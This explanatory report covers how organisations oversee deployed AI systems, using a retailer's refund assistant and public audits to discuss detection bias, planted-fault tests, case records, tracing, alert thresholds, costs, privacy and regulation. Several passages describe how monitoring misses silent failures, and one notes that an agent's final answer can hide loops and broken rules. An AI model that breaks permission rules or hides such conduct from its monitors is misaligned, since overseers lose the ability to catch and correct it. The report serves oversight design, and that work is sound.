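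The auditors also tested the agency's chatbot, Charlie. It answered two of six questions accurately, while other public AI tools answered five, according to the result a member of parliament read out in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*. With only six questions, Charlie's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) adds that Charlie was a rule-based chatbot, so the test doesn't show how the agency would oversee a language model. The Canadian case is more useful as a warning that an organisation that gives little weight to its staff's accuracy may give as little to that of its AI systems, whether or not it measures what those systems save.

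### Why firms that look harder report more failures

A survey that asks firms how many AI failures they have had can count only the failures they detected. Suppose that two retailers each have 100 failures in a year, and one finds 60 of them while the other finds 10. The first will appear to have six times as many failures. If it also measures its benefits well, measuring benefits will appear to go with more failures, when it actually goes with better detection.

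VA is an extreme case of a misleadingly low count. The VA Office of Inspector General searched VA's patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, for any mention of AI and found none. The inspectors cite a study of AI-written clinical notes in which 1.5% of output was hallucinated, and 44% of those errors could have affected a patient's diagnosis or care if nobody corrected them. If those rates apply to sentences, 10,000 AI-written sentences would contain about 66 such errors. VA's tools may do better, and clinicians may correct many errors before saving a note, but it is hard to believe that there were no problems at all.

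A more likely explanation is that the reporting form had no category for AI, and a patient safety manager might have filed a report under the harm to the patient without realising that AI had played a part. VA has since planned to add an AI category and to train staff to recognise such cases. If this works, reports of AI problems will rise even if the tools become safer.

The number of known policy breaches at the Australian tax office is similarly hard to interpret. More than 2,000 staff used approved generative AI tools, and by December 2024 the office knew of six breaches. The person responsible had reported each one. Perhaps nearly everybody followed the rules, or perhaps the office learned only of breaches that people chose to admit.

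The same bias affects Monte Carlo's figures on silent failures. According to Sekuj, 61% of respondents said their monitored metrics had sometimes or often looked normal during a critical data problem. Those respondents must have learned of the problem in some other way. A firm with no other way of finding such problems would truthfully answer that it knew of none, and so would appear to have better monitoring.

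Reports of damage depend on measurement too. Among organisations that detected data problems days later than they considered acceptable, 72% reported a significant or severe effect on the business, compared with 22% of those that detected them at an acceptable speed. Slow detection probably increases the damage, but people may also judge a delay unacceptable because the damage was severe. A firm that can't measure business results may never learn how severe it was.

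### The table that would settle the question

A fair test would judge every organisation by the same failure, which means that somebody outside has to supply it. The Canadian auditors did something similar when they asked questions whose correct answers they already knew. To test detection, auditors could go further and plant a fault, with the agreement of a few senior managers. At the refund desk, they could make the assistant wrongly refuse 20 valid claims a day from dummy customers, and record whether the staff responsible noticed within a week. They would also check whether the retailer had estimated the assistant's benefit in the past year using a baseline or a comparison group. Each organisation would then fall into one of four cells:

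| | Noticed the planted fault within a week | Did not notice |
|---|---|---|
| Had measured the benefit | A | B |
| Had not measured the benefit | C | D |

The auditors should compare A / (A + B) with C / (C + D), the shares of each row that noticed the fault. If the true shares were a half and a third, as in the example with large and small firms, they would need about 136 organisations in each row to detect the difference by the usual standard. They would also have to compare organisations of similar size, with similar skills and AI systems, which would take many more organisations. They should plant several kinds of fault, because a firm that quickly notices an outage may still miss a wrong answer.

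None of the audits and surveys described here includes such a table. The focus groups held by Leest and colleagues come closest, but they covered only seven teams, and tracking the health of a running service is weaker evidence that a team can detect failures than noticing a planted fault.

The Netherlands Court of Audit could make a rough comparison without another survey, because it asked about both results and risk assessments for every system. Leaving out the experiments, it could count how many of the 120 systems in use have known results, a risk assessment, both or neither. Risk assessment is a poor substitute for detection, but the count would show whether the systems with unknown results are also the ones without risk assessments.

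## The records that oversight needs

Poor records hampered the auditors at the Australian tax office. The retailer can avoid that problem by keeping one record for each refund request. A minimum record has nine fields, nearly all of which also help measure benefits.

### One refund case, field by field

A customer asks for a refund on a leaking kettle 45 days after buying it. The retailer has just extended its return period from 30 to 60 days, but the assistant's document search still retrieves the old policy.

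| Field | Entry for this case |
|---|---|
| Case number and times | 48213, received and decided at 09:14 on 3 March |
| Model and prompt version | The supplier's name for the model that answered; version 31 of the retailer's standing instructions |
| Input and retrieved documents | The customer's message; an order dated 17 January; version 12 of the returns policy |
| Output | Refusal, because the 30-day return period has ended |
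| Tool calls and permissions used | Order lookup and policy search, both allowed; no payment |
| Human edits or overrides | A team leader reversed the refusal on 9 March |
| Review label | "Wrong, outdated policy", from a check after a complaint |
| Complaint | Email on 6 March |
| Final result | Refund of £32 on 10 March; staff found a leak in the returned kettle |

The retrieved documents show the cause of the refusal. A reviewer who saw only the message and the refusal could not tell whether the assistant had found the wrong policy, found none or misread the right one, and each fault needs a different repair. Naveed and colleagues also say in their 2026 review that a firm has to assess the search and the answer separately when a system looks up documents before answering. Once the retailer knows the cause, it can find and correct every other refusal based on version 12 since the policy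 changed, without waiting for more complaints. A script can also flag any later case that relies on an expired policy.

Each case record needs to identify the version of the instructions as well as the model. In April 2026, an instruction from Anthropic limiting the length of answers made Claude Code worse, although the model had not changed. The retailer can store each version of its instructions once and put only the version number in the case record.

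For each tool call, the record should show what the assistant asked for, what came back and which permission allowed it. Naveed and colleagues point out that an agent's final answer can hide repeated loops, needless calls and broken rules. The record should also include blocked attempts, because they reveal a fault even though nobody loses money. Sidhu and colleagues observe that mature high-risk industries collect such near misses systematically, while AI has no widely used equivalent.

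When someone overrides a decision, the record should keep the original. If the team leader replaces "refused" with "paid", the case will later look as if the assistant decided it correctly.

The review label needs to include how the case was selected for review, because reviewers find errors in about 2% of random cases but in 27% of those the grader model flags. A manager who pooled 100 random checks with 100 flagged ones would see an error rate of about 14.5%. The final result will stay blank for many cases, and a blank must not count as a correct decision.

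| Field | Failures it helps to detect | Use in measuring benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Case number and times | Outages and technical errors | Yes, for volumes and waiting times |
| Model and prompt version | Drift | Yes, to compare versions |
| Input and retrieved documents | Wrong answers, drift | Yes, to compare similar cases |
| Output | Wrong answers, drift | Yes, with the final result |
| Tool calls and permissions used | Misbehaviour, technical errors | Little, except for running costs |
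| Human edits or overrides | Wrong answers, drift | Yes, for the cost of rework |
| Review label | Wrong answers, drift, and misbehaviour if reviewers check actions | Yes, for quality |
| Complaint | Wrong answers, mainly refusals | Yes, for cost and quality |
| Final result | Wrong answers, and misbehaviour through reconciliation | Yes |

To compare the assistant's costs with those of staff, the retailer must also record the staff minutes spent on each case and whether the case went to the assistant or to the comparison group. It must keep the same record for cases that staff decide.

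### How traces join the fields

A trace gives every step of a request the same identifier. When the kettle claim arrives, the retailer's software creates the identifier and passes it with each call to the document search, the model and the order system. Each step records when it started and ended and which step called it, so a monitoring tool can rebuild the sequence. If one system fails to pass the identifier on, the later steps look like a separate request. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure among the challenges of monitoring AI.

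The trace of the kettle claim ends within seconds, when the assistant sends the refusal. The complaint arrives three days later in another system, and the payment a week later in a third, so a trace covers roughly the first five fields. To link the other four to it, the retailer has to enter the case number in the trace and in its review, complaints and payment systems.

Many firms keep only some of their traces to save money. If the retailer kept a random 1%, there would be a 99% chance that the trace containing the kettle claim was missing when the complaint arrived. Some tools wait until requests have finished and then keep the traces of those that were slow or produced an error, but a silent failure usually finishes on time and without an error.

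OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI set standard names for the data that software reports, such as the number of tokens and the tools a model called. Common names let a firm change its monitoring product without rewriting every report. The conventions also have separate names for the model a firm requested and the model that answered. This helps the firm detect drift, because a supplier may accept a general product name and answer with whichever version is current. At the end of 2025, OpenTelemetry still classed these conventions as in development, so the names could change between releases.

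A firm can have tracing switched on and still lack the text of its cases. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, software makers should leave out prompts and answers unless the firm opts in, because the text may contain personal data. In 2025, Microsoft's tracing for Azure AI left the text out by default, whereas OpenLLMetry, an open-source tool, and OpenAI's software kit for building agents included it. The retailer should open a few of its own traces to see what they contain. No product can record by default what happened outside the software, such as whether the kettle leaked.

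### Thresholds, owners and response times

A log that nobody reads detects nothing. For every signal, the retailer has to decide what value calls for action, who must act and how soon. Its plan might look like this:

| Signal | Threshold | Owner | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed requests | 14.4 times the rate the target allows, over an hour | Engineer on call | 15 minutes |
| Payment without a matching permission | One case | Head of payments | One hour |
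| Refusals for one product | Far above the product's usual rate | Returns manager | Same day |
| Errors in the random sample | Cumulative total of 10 | Customer service manager | One working day |
| Complaints about one product | Three in a week | Complaints team leader | Two working days |

Proof of oversight should include a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for intervention and a route for escalation, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The article does not accept an organisational chart as proof, though many firms offer one.

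A firm can follow only as many signals as its staff have time to investigate. Naveed and colleagues found that existing methods largely automate detecting problems, but people still do much of the work of setting up monitors, investigating and responding. Suppose the retailer tests the refusal rate of 2,000 products every day. If each test has a 1% risk of a false alarm, the returns manager gets 20 false alarms a day, which take five hours to investigate at 15 minutes each. If the retailer lowers the risk to one in 10,000, there is one false alarm every five days. The kettle fault would still stand out, because even if the assistant normally refuses 30% of claims, the chance of it refusing 20 in a row is far below one in a billion.

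The owner also needs a practical way to respond when an alarm proves right. Switching off the whole assistant would leave staff with 10,000 decisions a day, or 1,000 hours of work at six minutes each. Sending staff only the claims about one kettle might take three hours of staff time. The retailer should therefore build in advance a way to withdraw single products, payment types or permissions from the assistant.

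### What the plan costs

Reviewing 200 decisions a day at six minutes each takes 20 staff hours. The refund desk runs seven days a week, so the reviews take 140 hours a week, equivalent to four full-time staff working 35 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. At £20 an hour including overheads, the reviews cost £400 a day, or 4p per request. If the assistant saves 50p per request, the reviews use up 8% of that saving.

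Doing only 50 reviews a day would save the retailer about £110,000 a year. But it would take 35 days instead of nine to detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3%, and the assistant would make about 2,600 more wrong decisions in the meantime. If one such rise happens each year, the larger sample pays for itself when a wrong decision costs the retailer and the customer more than about £42 in total. At £20 per wrong decision, the larger sample costs more than it saves, though it may be worth having for other reasons.

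The retailer can run reviews and respond to alarms without knowing how much money the assistant saves, but it needs to know what an error costs to decide sensibly how many reviews to pay for.

Storing the text costs very little compared with the reviewers, who cost about £12,000 a month. If a record takes up 20 kilobytes, 10,000 requests a day produce 73 gigabytes a year. At 2p per gigabyte per month, keeping a full year's records costs about £1.50 a month. A monitoring supplier could charge a hundred times as much, and the bill would still be only about £150 a month. Photographs cost more to store. If each customer attaches three photos of three megabytes each, a year's worth takes up about 33,000 gigabytes and costs around £660 a month, which is a reason to delete them once the time for appeals has passed.

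Apart from the reviews, the largest cost is probably the engineers' time to connect the complaints and payment systems. Most of that cost comes at the start, and firms need the same connections to measure benefits.

### Privacy

A refund record can contain a name, an address, payment details and anything else the customer wrote, such as details of an illness. Every copy adds to the damage a leak could do. European data protection law also forbids firms from keeping personal data for longer than their purpose requires, so they need a better reason to keep it than that it might be useful one day.

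The retailer can reduce the conflict by splitting each record in two. One part holds the customer's message, the retrieved documents and the assistant's reply, and the retailer deletes it after, say, six months. The other part holds only codes for the versions, product, decision, permissions, review label and result. The retailer can keep this part for several years to compare error rates and costs over time. But after deleting the first part, it can no longer review old decisions again, for example if it later finds that a reviewer was too strict.

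A coded record can still identify a customer, since a date, a postcode and an unusual product may be enough. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on attacks that undo such protection. The retailer should therefore limit who can open even the coded part, although such limits make faults harder to investigate, as Anthropic found in 2025.

With the writing assistant, the personal data belong largely to the firm's own staff. A full log would let managers read every clumsy first draft and every question an employee was embarrassed to ask a colleague. Some staff would then use private accounts on other AI services, where the firm would have no records.

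### What a customer cannot see

A firm that rents a model can record what it sent, what came back, how long the answer took and which version the supplier reported. It normally can't see which servers handled the request, what software selected the tokens or whether the supplier added instructions of its own. The supplier may return only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none of it. A customer's "model version" field would not have shown any of the three bugs that affected Anthropic's models in 2025.

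The supplier, by contrast, can see its servers but not whether the kettle leaked. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single organisation can see every sign of harm, because the signs are spread among cloud providers, developers and the firms that use their products.

Banks have long faced the same difficulty with models they buy. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a bank that doesn't receive a supplier's code, data or methods should still monitor the model and compare its outputs with real results. The retailer can do the same with its own reviews and a fixed set of test cases. It can also ask in its contract for notice of model changes, prompt fault reports and the right to stay on one version for a time. Large customers can get such terms more easily than small ones, but neither kind of customer can fully check that the supplier keeps to them.

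### What the EU AI Act requires

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system must be able to log events automatically, the firm that deploys it must monitor it and keep the logs, and the supplier must collect and analyse data on its performance after sale. A system that scores loan or job applicants would generally count as high-risk, but a shop's refund assistant normally would not.

The European Commission's *Article 26* summarises the deploying firm's duties. The firm must follow the supplier's instructions, provide competent human oversight, monitor the system, keep logs for at least six months, and report risks and incidents. None of these duties requires it to measure what it gains from the system. The exact wording, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, limits the logging duty to logs that the system generates automatically and that are under the firm's control. A firm could comply with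 this duty while keeping no record of complaints or final results, and it could not then tell from its logs whether the decisions were right.

Even firms with general retention policies may struggle to comply. IAPP warns that mid-market companies often cannot prove that those policies cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

The duties on logging and deployer monitoring do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law entered into force six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The law moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The EU's reasons for the delay included missing technical standards and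 the late setup of national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

The date for the supplier's monitoring duty is less clear. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists the duty, along with the reporting of serious incidents, as applicable since 2 August 2026 for AI in some regulated products. But the European Union has postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and it is hard to see what the duty could cover until those rules apply. Suppliers will also have to wait for a voluntary template for monitoring plans, which the Commission must publish by 2 September 2027.

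The deadline for reporting a serious incident is two days for grave disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other cases, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Each deadline runs from when the supplier or the deploying firm becomes aware of the incident. A firm that takes six months to notice a failure and then reports it promptly can meet the deadline, so the Act relies on the monitoring duties to make firms notice sooner.

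### What US federal agencies must do

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how US federal agencies are run, issued memorandum M-25-21 on agencies' use of AI. Rao and colleagues cite its requirement for continuous monitoring. The memorandum gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring and human oversight.

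The impact assessment must state the system's purpose and expected benefit, so M-25-21 covers benefits as well as failures. But an expected benefit is only a forecast and does not replace measuring outcomes.

Much depends on the label "high-impact", as the difference between the note-writing tools at the Department of Veterans Affairs showed.

### What bank supervisors expect

For 15 years, the main American guidance on models in banking was a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026.

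The new guidance treats *outcomes analysis* and *ongoing monitoring* as separate parts of checking a model. In outcomes analysis, a bank compares the model's outputs with what happened, for example predicted loan defaults with actual ones. In ongoing monitoring, it checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. The two overlap, since a bank can analyse outcomes as part of its regular monitoring.

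Both activities are mostly forms of failure detection. This distinction is therefore separate from the one between measuring benefits and detecting failures, though the two are easy to confuse. Outcomes analysis mainly checks a model's outputs against actual outcomes, and a bank could show that its model predicts defaults accurately without knowing whether the model has made it any money.

SR 26-2 also has a narrow reach. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank simply for departing from it. It excludes generative AI and AI agents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, promised in *Model Risk Management* (2026) to issue a request for information on how banks use these systems.

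In November 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework that does cover these systems. It calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework creates no requirements for banks but indicates what examiners may consider, including whether a bank monitors both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

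State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the agencies' umbrella group also published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners.

### Less for the writing assistant

Keeping all nine fields for every email draft would be excessive. The OCC framework suggests classifying systems by the consequences of failure and by how much they can do on their own, regardless of technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent authorized to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. The refund assistant and the writing assistant differ in much the same way.

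For the writing assistant, the firm could keep one entry in a list of its AI systems, giving the owner, the supplier and the permitted uses, and stating that the tool may not send anything. A scheduled test would show whether the tool is working, and staff could report errors to an email address. Once a month, somebody could check the figures in 20 random summaries against their source documents, which would take two hours at six minutes each. If 5% of summaries contain a false figure, 20 checks have a 64% chance of finding at least one. Twenty checks a month are too few to follow a trend, but they would soon show the firm that staff need to check figures before using them.

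The firm may not need to measure the benefits very precisely either. If the tool costs £20 a month for each user and an hour of staff time also costs £20, the tool pays for itself if it saves each user about three minutes per working day. A trial precise enough to distinguish a 4% gain from a 6% gain would not change the decision to keep it. A trial becomes more worthwhile if users doubt that the tool saves even three minutes, or if the price rises tenfold.

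Light oversight is safe only while the use stays the same. The Federal Reserve suggests that banks identify the models they consider immaterial, monitor their performance and watch for conditions that could make them material. The firm with the writing assistant could record such conditions in its list and review the tool's entry if the tool gained permission to send emails, if its text started to reach customers without a person reading it first, or if managers began using its summaries to choose between job applicants.
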